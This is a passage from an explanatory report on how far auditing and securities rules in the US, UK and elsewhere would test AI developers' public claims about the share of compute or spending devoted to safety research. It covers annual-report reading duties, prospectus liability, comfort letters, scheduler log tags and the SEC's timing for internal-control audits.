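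The PCAOB calls a false statement that does not conflict with the accounts a "material misstatement of fact", and the 6% figure would be one. Unlike the IAASB, the PCAOB does not separately require the auditor to compare the text with what the auditor learned in the audit. The auditor has to respond only after noticing, while reading, something it believes is false. The partner who remembered the board minute would notice the 6%, so this difference would matter mainly when nobody recalled the 3% straight away.

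Before objecting to a statement, an American auditor should consider that it may lack the expertise to assess the statement, that there may be no standards for presenting such information, and that the company may have a different but valid opinion. All three could apply to a safety share. If the auditor still has a valid concern, it should propose that the company consult someone else, such as its lawyer.

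If the auditor is still convinced that the statement is false, it should write to the company and the audit committee and consider taking legal advice. The PCAOB leaves any further action to the auditor's judgement and does not specifically require a public statement. AS 2710 also does not require every audit report to include a section on other information. Anthropic's shareholders may therefore find nothing in the audit report about how the auditor treated the rest of the annual report, not even a sentence excluding it from the opinion.

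In 2013, the PCAOB proposed a stronger rule, under which auditors would evaluate the other information using evidence from the audit and report the result. The proposal was part of a wider project on auditors' reports, which the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2017) lists as Docket 034. In 2017, the PCAOB adopted new rules for the audit report but left AS 2710 in place.

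### Private companies in the United States

Auditors of private American companies follow AU-C 720, which the AICPA revised in July 2019 through its Statement on Auditing Standards No. 137 (BenefitsLink, *Text of AICPA SAS No. 137*, 2019). The revised rule is closer to the international standard than the PCAOB's rule is. According to *AU-C 720 Other Information in Documents Containing Audited Financial Statements*, a chapter of the *Wiley Practitioner's Guide to GAAS 2023*, auditors consider whether the text conflicts with the accounts, but only have to remain alert for conflicts with what they learned in the audit and for statements that are false or misleading.

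The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY, 2018) opposed the term "misstatement of the other information" in the AICPA's draft standard because it thought the term would broaden auditors' responsibilities. The AICPA kept the term in the final standard.

OpenAI's auditor probably works under AU-C 720, which covers information in an annual report. Like many private American companies, OpenAI does not publish an annual report with its accounts. The auditor may therefore have nothing it must read under that rule, whatever the company publishes about safety elsewhere.

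### The United Kingdom and Ireland

British law gives the auditor an additional duty. Many companies must publish a strategic report, in which the directors describe the business, its main risks and its performance. Under section 496 of the Companies Act 2006, the auditor must give an opinion on whether this report is consistent with the financial statements and meets the legal requirements for its contents. The auditor must also state whether it has found any material misstatements in the report and, if so, indicate what they are.

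This duty is stronger than the international one because the auditor gives a positive opinion on part of the text, but it would still do little to test a safety share. A 6% figure in the strategic report of Google DeepMind's British company would be consistent with the accounts as long as nothing in them conflicted with it. The auditor looks for misstatements using what it learned during the audit, and an ordinary audit would not reveal how much compute went to safety. The opinion would also cover only the British company, not the rest of Alphabet.

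The British definition of an annual report is also slightly wider, and includes documents that the company incorporates by cross-reference or distributes to shareholders with the report. If a British developer did this with a separate report on AI safety, the auditor would have to read that too. A British auditor can't sign until the board has approved all the other information, so it should not discover an error in the annual report after signing.

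The FRC revised its version of ISA 720 in May 2026. The previous edition distinguished ordinary other information from "statutory other information", meaning the parts on which the law requires the auditor to report publicly, such as the strategic report. *Enhancing Auditor’s Reports* (2025), the FRC's consultation paper for the change, argued that this distinction had become less important because investors were paying more attention to sustainability and climate information, not all of which was statutory.

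Under the revised standard, the auditor treats all other information in the same way. The auditor must find out whether any legal requirements apply to the information and how the company prepares it, but only as far as necessary and based on work already done in the audit. The auditor then considers whether the information appears to break those requirements. This has little effect on a voluntary safety figure, which may not be subject to any legal requirements.

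The FRC's *Enhanced Auditor Reporting* (2026) summarises 27 responses to the draft, 17 of which supported removing the distinction in principle. But many respondents, both supporters and opponents, feared that auditors would have to study every law that might apply to an annual report and judge voluntary statements outside their expertise. The draft had dropped wording that limited auditors to what they learned during the audit. The FRC restored that limit and stated that the change requires no additional work.

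The new version applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026, although auditors may adopt it early. If a company's financial year is the calendar year, the new version must first be used for its 2027 accounts, which will appear in 2028. Until then, auditors can keep using the 2019 edition, which the FRC's *ISA (UK) 720* page lists as current with updates from September 2025.

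Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, revised the country's own version, *ISA (Ireland) 720*, in December 2025. Irish auditors must also give an opinion on whether the directors' report is consistent with the accounts. That opinion is little help to outsiders looking at OpenAI Ireland, which published only its balance sheet and notes for 2024.

| Rule | Where it applies | Conflicts with what the auditor learned in the audit | Section on other information in the audit report |
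|---|---|---|---|
| ISA 720 | Most countries outside the United States, often in a national version | The auditor must consider whether there are any | Required |
| AS 2710 | Companies listed in the United States | The auditor responds if it becomes aware of a false statement | Not required |
| AU-C 720 | Private American companies that publish an annual report | The auditor remains alert for them | Required |
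| ISA (UK) 720 | United Kingdom | The auditor must consider whether there are any, and do the work it judges necessary to find them | Required, with separate conclusions on the strategic report |

### Why the IAASB did not require more

The IAASB considered a stronger duty when it wrote the current standard. It began the revision because investors were giving more weight to the parts of annual reports outside the accounts. Its first draft in 2012 met serious objections, and a second in 2014 drew 73 comment letters. IAASB staff set out the arguments in a *Basis for Conclusions* accompanying the final text.

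Several international regulators that commented wanted firmer rules. They complained that the word "consider" was imprecise and hard to translate. They also wanted some optional procedures, such as asking for a reconciliation, to be compulsory. They proposed that auditors do specific work even on text unrelated to the accounts.

Other commenters wanted auditors to do less. Some argued that auditors might lack the expertise to judge non-financial statements or predictions, and so should not have to read and consider them. Others pointed out that without suitable criteria, auditors would struggle to decide whether such statements were wrong or incomplete.

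The IAASB kept the duty to read everything but chose its words to avoid suggesting assurance. It took "consider" to mean "reflect upon", and rejected "evaluate", "assess" and "conclude" because people might think they implied an assurance engagement. It dropped the phrase "limited procedures" partly because readers might confuse it with "limited assurance", a recognised type of engagement that involves less work than an audit. It also did not want to make auditors search all their files for conflicts, and decided that no single set of procedures could define staying alert. Fourteen of the 16 members present voted for the standard.

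The objection about criteria is strong when the claim is about the share of spending that goes to safety. To evaluate the 6% figure, an auditor would need an agreed definition of safety research and records that the company had sorted by that definition, and changing the verb in the auditing standard would not provide them.

Auditors' lack of expertise is a weaker argument against the compulsory procedures that the regulators proposed, because asking management for the calculation behind a percentage takes little expertise. The request would expose a company that had no calculation, or one that had divided the wrong numbers. A company with a careful calculation and a very generous definition of safety would still pass, but the auditor would at least have seen the definition.

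### What readers think the auditor has checked

The IAASB was also worried about an "expectations gap", the difference between what auditors do and what readers think they do. A minority of commenters objected to the phrase "we have nothing to report" because readers might take it as assurance. Some wanted to leave out any mention of staying alert because they thought readers could misunderstand it.

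One regulator suggested that the audit report state plainly that auditors need not gather extra evidence about the other information. The IAASB rejected this as too technical for investors and other readers. It kept the phrase "nothing to report" and the statement that the audit opinion does not cover the other information. A careful reader can therefore learn that the auditor gives no assurance on a safety claim, but may not realise that the auditor could have read the claim without checking any evidence for it.

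The revised British standard may make this harder to see, because it will let auditors move the description of their duties to an appendix or refer readers to the FRC's website. The FRC (2026) wants to shorten audit reports, which it describes as often full of standard wording that adds little for readers. But the statement that the opinion does not cover the other information must stay in the report.

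The comment letters are weak evidence of what readers believe, because they mostly record what accountants, regulators and other professionals expected readers to think. A better test would be to show investors an annual report with a safety figure and ask which parts the auditor had checked. Omitting the auditor's disclaimer from some copies would show whether it affects their answers.

In 2015 the IAASB also thought that errors which auditors find and companies refuse to correct were likely to be rare in documents that arrive after the auditor has signed. This was a judgement, not a count of audit reports, and even a very low count would be difficult to interpret. Companies may correct most errors when the auditor objects, which leaves no public trace, or auditors may seldom know enough to object. In both cases, the audit report would state that there was nothing to report.

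## Do auditors look at blog posts, pledges or the prospectus?

OpenAI published its 20% pledge on its website, Sam Altman revised it on X, and Anthropic published its 6% estimate in a web post. Auditors do not have to read any of these, because their duty to read what a company writes about itself covers only the annual report. In the United States, separate rules also require the auditor to read the prospectus before the company sells its shares.

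Auditors can read a client's blog, and many probably do. The PCAOB tells them to consider reading public information about the company, including transcripts of its calls with investors, when they assess where the accounts might be wrong. If a developer announced on its blog that it had stopped a large training run, the auditor might ask whether the developer still had to pay for the idle chips. A post about how much research compute went to safety would seldom raise a question about the accounts.

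### Documents outside the annual report

Under ISA 720, whether a document is part of the annual report depends on its purpose. The IAASB accepts that a company may publish its annual report only on its website. A blog post on the same site is still not part of the report, because the company did not write it to tell its owners about the year's results.

ISA 720 does not require the auditor to search a company's website for information outside the annual report. Even when the annual report is published only on the website, the auditor works from the copy the company supplies and need not check that the website shows the same text. If a developer put safety at 3% of its spending in its annual report and 6% in a blog post, its auditor could comply fully with ISA 720 and never see the contradiction.

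When it is unclear whether a document counts as part of the annual report, the auditor considers when the company publishes it, why, and for whom. Anthropic's yearly public benefit report is a borderline case. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders on its public purpose at least every two years, so the report shares some of its readers with an annual report. But it covers progress toward the goals in the company's charter, which makes it more like the corporate social responsibility reports that the IAASB normally doesn't count as part of an annual report. The American rule that will apply to Anthropic, AS 2710, is simpler because it covers only documents that contain the audited accounts, which excludes a public benefit report without them.

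A developer may also be planning a voluntary safety report when the auditor is about to sign the audit opinion. If management can't yet confirm what the safety report is for or when it will appear, the auditor does not have to treat it as part of the annual report.

Under paragraph 7 of ISA 720, the standard does not apply to preliminary announcements of results or to share-offering documents, including prospectuses. The first exclusion matters because companies often announce their results before publishing the annual report and discuss them on a call with investors. An executive who wanted to impress investors with a safety figure might well cite it there.

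| Where the claim appears | Example | Must the auditor read it as part of the annual report? |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Anthropic's post with the 6% estimate | No |
| Chief executive's essay | Dario Amodei's essays on his own website | No |
| Model documentation | A system card, which describes a new model and its safety tests | No; it is closest to a product responsibility report |
| Safety framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No |
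| Testimony | A written statement to a Senate committee | No |
| Results announcement or investor presentation | Slides for a call about quarterly results | No |
| Public benefit report | Anthropic's report for 2026 | Probably not |
| Annual report | Anthropic's first, due in early 2027 | Yes |
| Prospectus | The main part of Anthropic's Form S-1 | No, but separate US rules apply |

If Anthropic repeated the 6% figure in its annual report, its auditor would have to read that sentence, but not the blog post it came from.

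### Pledges that become debts

Auditors do examine some promises, wherever the company made them. Under US GAAP, a company that unconditionally promises money to another organisation generally records an expense and a debt when it makes the promise. OpenAI's announcement of $10 million in safety grants was probably too general to create a debt, because it invited researchers to apply. An unconditional promise of $200,000 to a particular university would have created one, and an auditor could have checked whether the accounts included it.

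OpenAI's 20% compute pledge, by contrast, created no debt, because no outside party had a contract entitling it to the compute and a company cannot owe compute to its own research team. OpenAI's accounts would have been the same whether or not it meant to keep the pledge.

### The auditor's part of a prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of shares sue over false or misleading statements in a registration statement. The company, its accountants and several other groups can be liable, but an accountant is liable only for the part that it certified and agreed to be named as certifying. The PCAOB's *AS 4101*, the standard on auditors' duties in such filings, quotes the law as covering any "accountant, engineer, or appraiser" who has given this consent.

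The consent is a short letter that the company files with the registration statement, in which the audit firm agrees to let the company use its audit report and, usually, name the firm as an expert in accounting and auditing. The company can't complete the registration without this letter, which gives the auditor real power but does not make it responsible for the rest of the document. If a prospectus claimed a safety share of 6% in its description of the business and the true share were 3%, a buyer could not hold the auditor liable for that sentence under Section 11, because the auditor never certified it.

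This limit is sensible because buyers rely on an accountant's professional authority when they read the accounts, but have no reason to when they read about safety research. An engineer who certified, from compute logs, what share of compute went to safety, and who agreed to be named in the prospectus, could be liable for that figure much as an auditor is for the accounts.

An auditor can defend itself by proving that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe its part was true and complete. The legal standard is the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property. The auditor's belief must be reasonable on the day the registration takes effect, which may be months after the date of the audit report. Anthropic (2026) announced that the registration for its own offering took effect on 18 November.

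The auditor has Section 11 liability for only some of the financial pages of the prospectus. SEC rules exclude reports on reviews of interim accounts, so Anthropic's auditor has no Section 11 liability for a review of the company's accounts for the first nine months of 2026. The auditor would not have been liable under Section 11 for the 6% estimate even if Anthropic had put it in the notes to those accounts.

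AS 4101 also requires the auditor to read the passage in a filing that names it as an expert, along with other sections, to make sure that nothing suggests it has taken on more responsibility than it intends. The auditor would therefore probably object if a developer wrote "our auditor has confirmed our safety spending." The PCAOB quotes a 1939 SEC statement that "fundamental and primary responsibility" for the filing's accuracy rests on management.

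### What the auditor reads before the sale

The auditor is responsible for only part of the registration statement, but it generally should read the whole prospectus shortly before the registration takes effect. As with annual reports, it ought to see every safety claim in the document, including those far from the accounts.

However, the auditor reads for a narrower purpose, which is to find events since its audit report that affect the audited accounts or that the company needs to disclose in them, such as a new lawsuit or the failure of a large customer. It also questions the executives responsible for finance and accounting and gets their answers in writing. The PCAOB accepts that auditors become less likely to discover such events once the main audit is over, and lets them rely mostly on these inquiries.

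A former auditor that audited only earlier years does less. It generally reads the relevant parts of the prospectus and gets a letter from the new auditor about anything that might affect those years. The two consents in Anthropic's October filing suggest that one of its audit firms was in this position, and that firm may have had no reason to read a passage on safety.

AS 4101 also sets out what an auditor should do about accounting problems. The auditor should consider withholding its consent if the company refuses to correct its audited accounts for a newly discovered fact, or to revise unaudited interim accounts that break accounting rules. The standard includes no procedure for a false statement that doesn't affect any of the accounts.

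An auditor that knew a safety claim was false could still threaten to withhold its consent, and few companies would risk a share sale to keep one percentage in the prospectus. But reading the prospectus would rarely be enough for the auditor to find out that the claim was false.

### How a comfort letter works

The banks that sell the shares, known as underwriters, are more exposed than the auditor because they can be liable for a false statement anywhere in the registration statement, including one about safety. Their main defence is that they investigated reasonably and believed the document was accurate. The law lets them rely heavily on the auditor's opinion for the audited accounts. They have to investigate everything else, and they ask the auditor for a comfort letter to help.

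Under the PCAOB's *AS 6101*, which governs these letters, the banks decide what they want the auditor to check. The auditor can suggest procedures that other banks often request, but must not imply that these are enough. It sends a draft of the letter early so the banks can ask for more. It usually dates the final letter on or just before the day the registration takes effect, and stops the work behind it at an agreed cutoff a few days earlier. The banks may ask for a second letter when they pay for the shares.

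The Securities Act doesn't require a comfort letter, but, as Mayer Brown's *Top 10 Practice Tips* (2023) explains, underwriting contracts typically make one a condition of closing the sale. Rijo counts 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, on the cover of Anthropic's amended prospectus, so there was almost certainly a letter for that offering. The public is unlikely to see it, because the company does not file such letters with the SEC, and the PCAOB's recommended wording forbids the banks to quote or circulate them for any purpose other than their investigation of the company.

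The strength of the comfort depends on the type of information. For interim accounts it has reviewed, the auditor can give "negative assurance", which means it found nothing to suggest the accounts need a material change. For a single figure elsewhere in the prospectus, the auditor only describes what it compared and whether the numbers agreed. Auditors sometimes attach a copy of the prospectus with a symbol beside each figure they have checked and a key to the symbols. They cannot describe such a figure as "fairly presented", because that phrase is reserved for audit opinions.

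### Whether a safety share from compute logs would qualify

Paragraph .55 of AS 6101 limits the figures an auditor may comment on. The auditor may comment on dollar amounts, and percentages calculated from them, if they come from accounting records that are subject to the company's controls over financial reporting. The auditor may also comment on figures the company derived directly from those records by analysis or computation, and on other quantities taken from an accounting record if the same controls cover them.

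Anthropic's 6% is a share of computing power, not of dollars, so it could qualify only as one of these other quantities or as a figure derived from the accounting records. A developer that uses its compute logs to divide its compute bill between research and serving customers might argue that the logs are accounting records.

This argument is reasonable for total research hours but not for safety research hours. The safety label affects no figure in the accounts, so the company has no reason to cover it in its controls over financial reporting. If a company reports that 6 of every 100 research hours went to safety, the auditor might be able to comment on the total number of research hours but not on the share that went to safety.

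The examples in the standard support this reading. The PCAOB lists floor space, the number of employees and the backlog of orders as matters that auditors ordinarily should not comment on, even though anyone can measure a floor or count employees. The one exception is the number of employees in a given payroll period, presumably because it comes from the same payroll records as the figures for pay.

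Based on the text of the standard, a safety share taken from compute logs would ordinarily not qualify. It could qualify if the developer kept the safety labels in its accounting records and controlled them as strictly as the dollar amounts. The table shows how the same test applies to other claims a developer might make.

| Claim in a prospectus | May the auditor comment on it? |
|---|---|
| Safety research cost $600 million | Yes, if the ledger records safety costs separately and the company's financial controls cover them |
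| Safety was 6% of research expense | Yes, on the same conditions, because the percentage comes from dollar amounts |
| Safety used 6% of research compute | Ordinarily not |
| 200 people on the December payroll worked on safety | Only if the payroll records identify them and the controls cover that label |
| The company will give 20% of its compute to safety | No; there is no accounting record of a future share |

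Auditors give only limited support even to a figure that qualifies. When a company divides expenses between categories, the PCAOB requires any auditor's comment on the method to make clear that the division is largely arbitrary and that other acceptable methods might give very different results. This warning would suit a safety figure, because safety's share of spending can change greatly depending on how the company counts work that improves both safety and capability.

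The banks cannot get around paragraph .55 by ordering a separate report, because an auditor that issues a comfort letter may not give them another letter or report on the same offering that comments on a forbidden item. The banks would have to question the company's engineers, hire a different expert, or ask the chief financial officer to certify the number, as banks commonly do for figures the auditor will not cover.

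### Safety in Anthropic's registration statement

The cover of Anthropic's October filing links the company's legal structure to its commitment to AI safety, and the amendment of 2 November keeps the wording. According to both covers, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Both also carry the standard warning that no regulator has ruled on the prospectus's accuracy, followed by a statement that claiming otherwise is a crime. It would therefore be illegal to tell investors that the SEC had verified Anthropic's commitment to safety.

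Much of what Anthropic says about safety in its prospectus is in the risk factors, the section that warns investors what could go wrong. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes several of these warnings. Anthropic tells investors that a safety-related incident could badly damage its business even if the company was not at fault, and that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. It also warns that the regulation it supports could slow its growth. Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down the danger, and notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

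According to Rijo, the risk factors also contain the warning, added on 2 November, about the Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company reported in a further amendment on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Investors had good reason to care about this change, and the auditor should have read the final wording before the sale, but accounting rules don't cover whether a model has sped up research enough to meet such a threshold.

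A company must not mislead investors and must disclose what the rules require, but it can leave out its safety budget if no rule requires it and the omission does not make its other statements misleading. Lansing therefore overstated the law in expecting candour from the filing because companies in such documents are "legally bound to tell the whole truth".

Lansing quotes seven passages on safety and regulation at length, and none gives an amount of money or compute spent on safety. The filing is very long, so these passages are weak evidence about the rest of it, and Mowshowitz skipped many of the technical parts in his close reading. Published commentary therefore does not establish whether Anthropic repeated the 6% estimate in the filing or disclosed a safety expense in the notes to its accounts.

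The auditor would care more about where a safety spending figure appears than about whether it appears at all. The table covers the case in which the auditor has reviewed the interim accounts.

| Place in the registration statement | What the auditor does with a safety figure there | Section 11 liability for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors or description of the business | Reads it, and ordinarily could not comment on a share of compute in a comfort letter | No |
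| Notes to the interim accounts for 2026 | Covers it in a review, mainly by asking questions and comparing figures | No |
| Notes to the audited accounts for 2025 or earlier | Audits it as part of the accounts, unless the company has properly marked it as unaudited | Yes, if the figure is audited |

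## Do audits of internal control reach the records of safety work?

In a comfort letter, an auditor can comment on a figure only if the company's controls over financial reporting cover the records behind it. For most large listed companies, the auditor also gives a yearly opinion on those controls. At an AI developer, the auditor may therefore examine the system that logs what each chip was doing, and the company would probably record its safety research in the same system. But the auditor tests the entries that affect the accounts, and labeling work as safety research normally doesn't affect the accounts.

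### What counts as internal control over financial reporting

Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is the set of processes a company uses to make its financial statements reliable. In guidance for managers, the SEC (2007) described its purpose as reasonable assurance that financial reporting is reliable and that the published accounts follow accounting principles. SEC Rule 13a-15 adds that ICFR includes procedures to:

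- keep records that reflect the company's transactions and assets accurately and in reasonable detail;
- record transactions so that the company can prepare proper accounts, and make sure it spends money only as managers and directors have authorised;
- prevent or quickly detect any unauthorised use of the company's assets that could have a material effect on the accounts.

The references to authorisation are the best argument that ICFR covers safety compute. Suppose a board reserves 20% of research compute for a safety team, and a manager gives half of it to a product team. The manager has arguably used the company's chips without authority. But moving chips between research teams does not change the accounts, so it could not have the material effect the rule requires. The company also paid its chip supplier as the board had authorised. The manager may therefore have broken an internal policy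 even though ICFR did not fail.

Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess their company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) at the end of each year and publish the result in the annual report. SEC rules, which FindLaw reproduces, require them to name the framework they used, state whether the controls are effective and disclose any material weakness they find. Most American companies use a framework from COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations. The framework also covers operations and legal compliance, but managers need to report only on the part about financial reporting.

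Under Section 404(b), the auditor gives its own opinion on the controls. It normally combines this work with the audit of the accounts, in what is called an integrated audit. The auditor then has to test enough controls to support its opinion on them, whereas in an ordinary audit it can choose to test few controls and examine more transactions instead.

### How the auditor chooses which controls to test

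A large developer has thousands of controls, and the auditor tests only some of them. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* requires a "top-down" method, which starts from the accounts:

1. The auditor considers the risks to the financial statements as a whole, and the controls that apply across the company, such as the audit committee's oversight.
2. It identifies the significant accounts and disclosures, meaning those with a reasonable possibility of containing a material misstatement.
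3. For each one, it works out what could go wrong. It often does this by following a single transaction from its origin to the accounts, which auditors call a walkthrough.
4. It selects the controls that matter most for preventing or catching those errors, and tests whether they are well designed and whether staff follow them.

Safety spending falls outside the audit's scope at the second step. Research and development is a significant account at any large AI developer, but safety research is not a separate account, and accounting rules do not require its disclosure. The auditor therefore has no reason to ask what could go wrong with the safety figure or to look for controls over it. The PCAOB has changed one paragraph of the standard and added another, effective 15 December 2026, but the top-down steps remain the same.

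After the tests, the auditor judges how serious any faults are. A material weakness is a fault, or a combination of faults, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement in its accounts. The materiality threshold is the same as in the audit of the accounts. A single material weakness makes the opinion on ICFR adverse. Less serious faults that still deserve the audit committee's attention are called "significant deficiencies", and the auditor reports them in writing to the committee but not to the public.

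A company can have a material weakness and still publish correct accounts. If one employee can approve a $1 billion payment alone, the control is weak even if that employee has never made a mistake. The auditor may also catch errors that the company's controls missed, and the company can correct them before it publishes. The auditor can therefore give an adverse opinion on the controls and a clean opinion on the accounts.

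### One log entry with two tags

Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on compute for research and $10 billion on compute for serving customers. It reports the two costs on separate lines of its income statement, and its auditor has set materiality at $250 million. The developer splits its compute bill between the two lines using a log from its scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. Each job in the log has a use tag, "research" or "customers", and each research job also has a project tag, "safety" or "other".

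One entry records a job that used 200,000 GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, it cost $600,000.

| Field | Entry | Effect on the accounts if the entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 200,000 GPU-hours | The developer assigns too much or too little of its compute bill to research |
| Use tag | Research | $600,000 is on the wrong line of the income statement |
| Project tag | Safety | None |

If the job was really answering customers' questions, the developer has overstated research and development by $600,000 and understated its cost of revenue by the same amount. That is far below a threshold of $250 million, but if the scheduler made the same mistake on 1,000 similar jobs, the error would be $600 million. The auditor therefore has good reason to test the controls over the use tag. These might include having the scheduler reject any job without a tag and having the finance team compare the hours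 tagged "customers" each month with the usage records behind customers' bills.

Suppose the use tag is right but the project tag is wrong, because the job was part of training a commercial model. The $600,000 still belongs in research and development. A thousand such mistakes would overstate safety research by $600 million, but every line of the accounts would still be correct. Because no error in the project tag can misstate the accounts, poor control over it cannot be a material weakness. The developer could let any researcher change "other" to "safety", and its managers and auditor could both properly report that ICFR was effective.

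The project tag would matter to the auditor if amounts in the accounts depended on it. For instance, if a foundation had agreed to reimburse the developer for each hour of safety research, a false tag would make the developer's reported income wrong.

### What the audit might still reveal

Some controls protect both tags. Auditors usually test who can change the programs and data behind a significant account. If the developer locks each log entry when the job ends, nobody can later alter either tag, and the auditor may have checked that the lock works. This is useful evidence that the company did not rewrite its records before publishing a safety figure. But the lock preserves any tag that was already wrong. The developer might also lock only the fields that its finance team uses, and the auditor would not object.

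The audit also gives some support to the denominator of a safety share. Anthropic's 6%, for example, was a share of the compute it used for research and development. Well-tested controls over a use tag would make that kind of total more reliable, but not the amount of safety research within it. The support is weaker for a particular week, because the opinion on ICFR describes the controls at the end of the financial year. An auditor can still give a clean opinion if a control failed in July, provided the company has repaired it and the auditor has had time to test the repair.

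An auditor would take a deliberate lie about safety more seriously than a careless tag. The PCAOB treats fraud by senior managers, even in small amounts, as a sign of a material weakness, and expects the auditor to consider whether top managers act with integrity. A false figure on a website for the share of spending that goes to safety is not an error in the accounts, so it would probably not count as fraud for this purpose. Still, an auditor who knew that the chief financial officer had invented the figure would have reason to doubt the officer's statements about revenue.

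A practitioner in a separate assurance engagement could use the scheduler's logs as evidence for a safety share, but would first have to test whether the project tag is reliable.

### Disclosure controls

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers more subjects than Section 404. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Disclosure Controls and Procedures & Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* explains that the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and believe it contains no material misstatements or omissions. They must also vouch for the company's "disclosure controls and procedures". The SEC introduced that phrase in 2002 along with the certifications, according to FindLaw's *Securities and Exchange Commission Requires Internal Control Report for Annual Reports*.

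Disclosure controls are the procedures a company uses to get required information into its SEC reports correctly and on time. The information need not be financial. In 2023, the video game company Activision Blizzard agreed to pay $35 million to settle SEC charges that included a failure of these controls. The SEC found that the company lacked adequate procedures for collecting employees' complaints of workplace misconduct and passing them to the people who decided what to tell investors. The agency did not have to show that anything in the company's filings was false.

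An AI developer needs similar procedures for serious safety news. When Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, someone had to pass the researchers' assessment to the people drafting the filing. If a listed developer had no reliable way to pass on such assessments, its disclosure controls could be defective even if every figure in its accounts was right.

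A safety share is a weaker case, because SEC rules do not specifically require companies to disclose one. A company that never publishes the figure in a filing generally needs no disclosure controls for it. If Anthropic put the 6% in its annual report, two named executives would have to certify it along with the rest of the report, which nobody has to do for a blog post. But they certify only to the best of their knowledge, so an executive who honestly relied on a wrong number from the engineers would not have made a false certification.

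Under Rule 13a-15, managers must evaluate disclosure controls every quarter, or once a year at foreign companies such as Alibaba. The auditor gives no opinion on disclosure controls in either case. Some of these controls are also part of ICFR, because a company must disclose its accounts, and the auditor tests that shared group under Section 404(b). Procedures for reporting a safety incident are usually not in that group.

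### When an auditor must first report on Anthropic's controls

Anthropic must evaluate its disclosure controls, and its executives must sign their certifications, in the company's first annual report, which covers 2026 and is due by 31 March 2027. SpaceX already has these duties because it has filed a quarterly report for the three months to September 2026.

Both companies have longer to prepare for Section 404. Rule 13a-15, as FindLaw reproduces it, imposes the ICFR duty only on a company that filed, or had to file, an annual report for the previous year. Anthropic did not have to file one for 2025, so its first annual report can leave out the managers' assessment of ICFR and the auditor's opinion on it if the report includes a standard sentence explaining that the SEC gives newly public companies a transition period. The managers' assessment is first due in the report for 2027.

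Whether the auditor's opinion is due at the same time depends on the company's "filer status", which is based on the value of its shares held by outside investors, its revenue and how long it has been reporting to the SEC (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, 2026). Anthropic ticked the box for "non-accelerated filer" on the cover of its Form S-1, as did SpaceX on its own *Form S-1* (2026). Companies in this category, most of which are small, are exempt from the auditor's opinion.

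Both companies are in that category because they are new to SEC reporting, not because they are small. To become a "large accelerated filer" under the current rules, a company must have at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors, have reported to the SEC for at least 12 months and have filed at least one annual report. A newly listed company fails the last two tests however large it is. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to September, still lists the company as a non-accelerated filer.

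Anthropic should pass all three tests on 31 December 2027. Its annual report for that year, due by 29 February 2028, would have to include an auditor's opinion on its controls for the first time. The opinion would cover the controls as they stood about 17 months after the July 2026 week on which Anthropic based its 6% figure. SpaceX expects the same timetable. It told investors in its amended prospectus that its managers and its auditor would both first report on ICFR in its second annual report.

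### The SEC's proposal to postpone the opinion

The SEC proposed in May 2026 to rewrite these categories. According to Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026), a company would be a large accelerated filer only if outside investors held at least $2 billion of its shares on two successive annual measuring dates and it had reported to the SEC for at least 60 consecutive months. Every other company covered by the proposal would be a non-accelerated filer and would not need an auditor's opinion on its controls.

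The $2 billion test is unlikely to matter for Anthropic or SpaceX, but the 60-month requirement would. In *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, the law firm A&O Shearman describes the rule as a minimum five-year "on-ramp" that would apply regardless of the size of a company's public float (the value of its shares in outside hands). Anthropic began reporting in November 2026 and would complete its 60 months in November 2031. The first auditor's opinion on its controls would then probably come in its report for 2031, about four years later than under the current rules.

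| Anthropic's annual report | Current rules | The SEC's proposal, if it takes effect in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| For 2026, due in early 2027 | No report on ICFR | No report on ICFR |
| For 2027, due in early 2028 | Managers' assessment and auditor's opinion | Managers' assessment only |
| For 2028, 2029 and 2030 | Managers' assessment and auditor's opinion | Managers' assessment only |
| For 2031, due in early 2032 | Managers' assessment and auditor's opinion | Managers' assessment and auditor's opinion |

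The effect on Anthropic would also depend on when the new rules began. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that if they took effect in 2027, a company would reassess its status as of 31 December 2026. Anthropic will have been reporting for only about six weeks by then. If the rules took effect in 2028, after Anthropic had filed its report for 2027, its auditor might give one opinion on the controls and then none until 2032.

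The SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October 2026, and it appears not to have done so since. The SEC estimates that the proposal would newly exempt 26.7% of registered companies from the auditor's opinion, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would not be among them, because they have been reporting for much longer than five years and are well above the size threshold.

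The SEC wants to encourage more companies to go public by lowering the cost of being listed. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal in its current form. He argues that Congress meant the lighter rules for new companies to be temporary and to end under set conditions, and that the SEC would make exemption the default for about 81% of the domestic companies it analysed. He also questions whether the SEC has the power to do this. Congress exempted companies from Section 404(b) by referring to the SEC's own filer categories, so the agency can enlarge the exemption by redefining them.

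Companies are usually exempted because they are small or new. Anthropic is too large for the first reason to apply. The second is more reasonable, since a company that has grown this fast may need time to build and document its controls, but five years is a long time for a company whose compute contracts are already so large. A delay would make little difference to the checking of safety claims, because the auditor would not test a safety tag anyway. However, investors would lose an independent opinion on the controls behind the company's total research costs.

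### Known weaknesses at SpaceX and Anthropic

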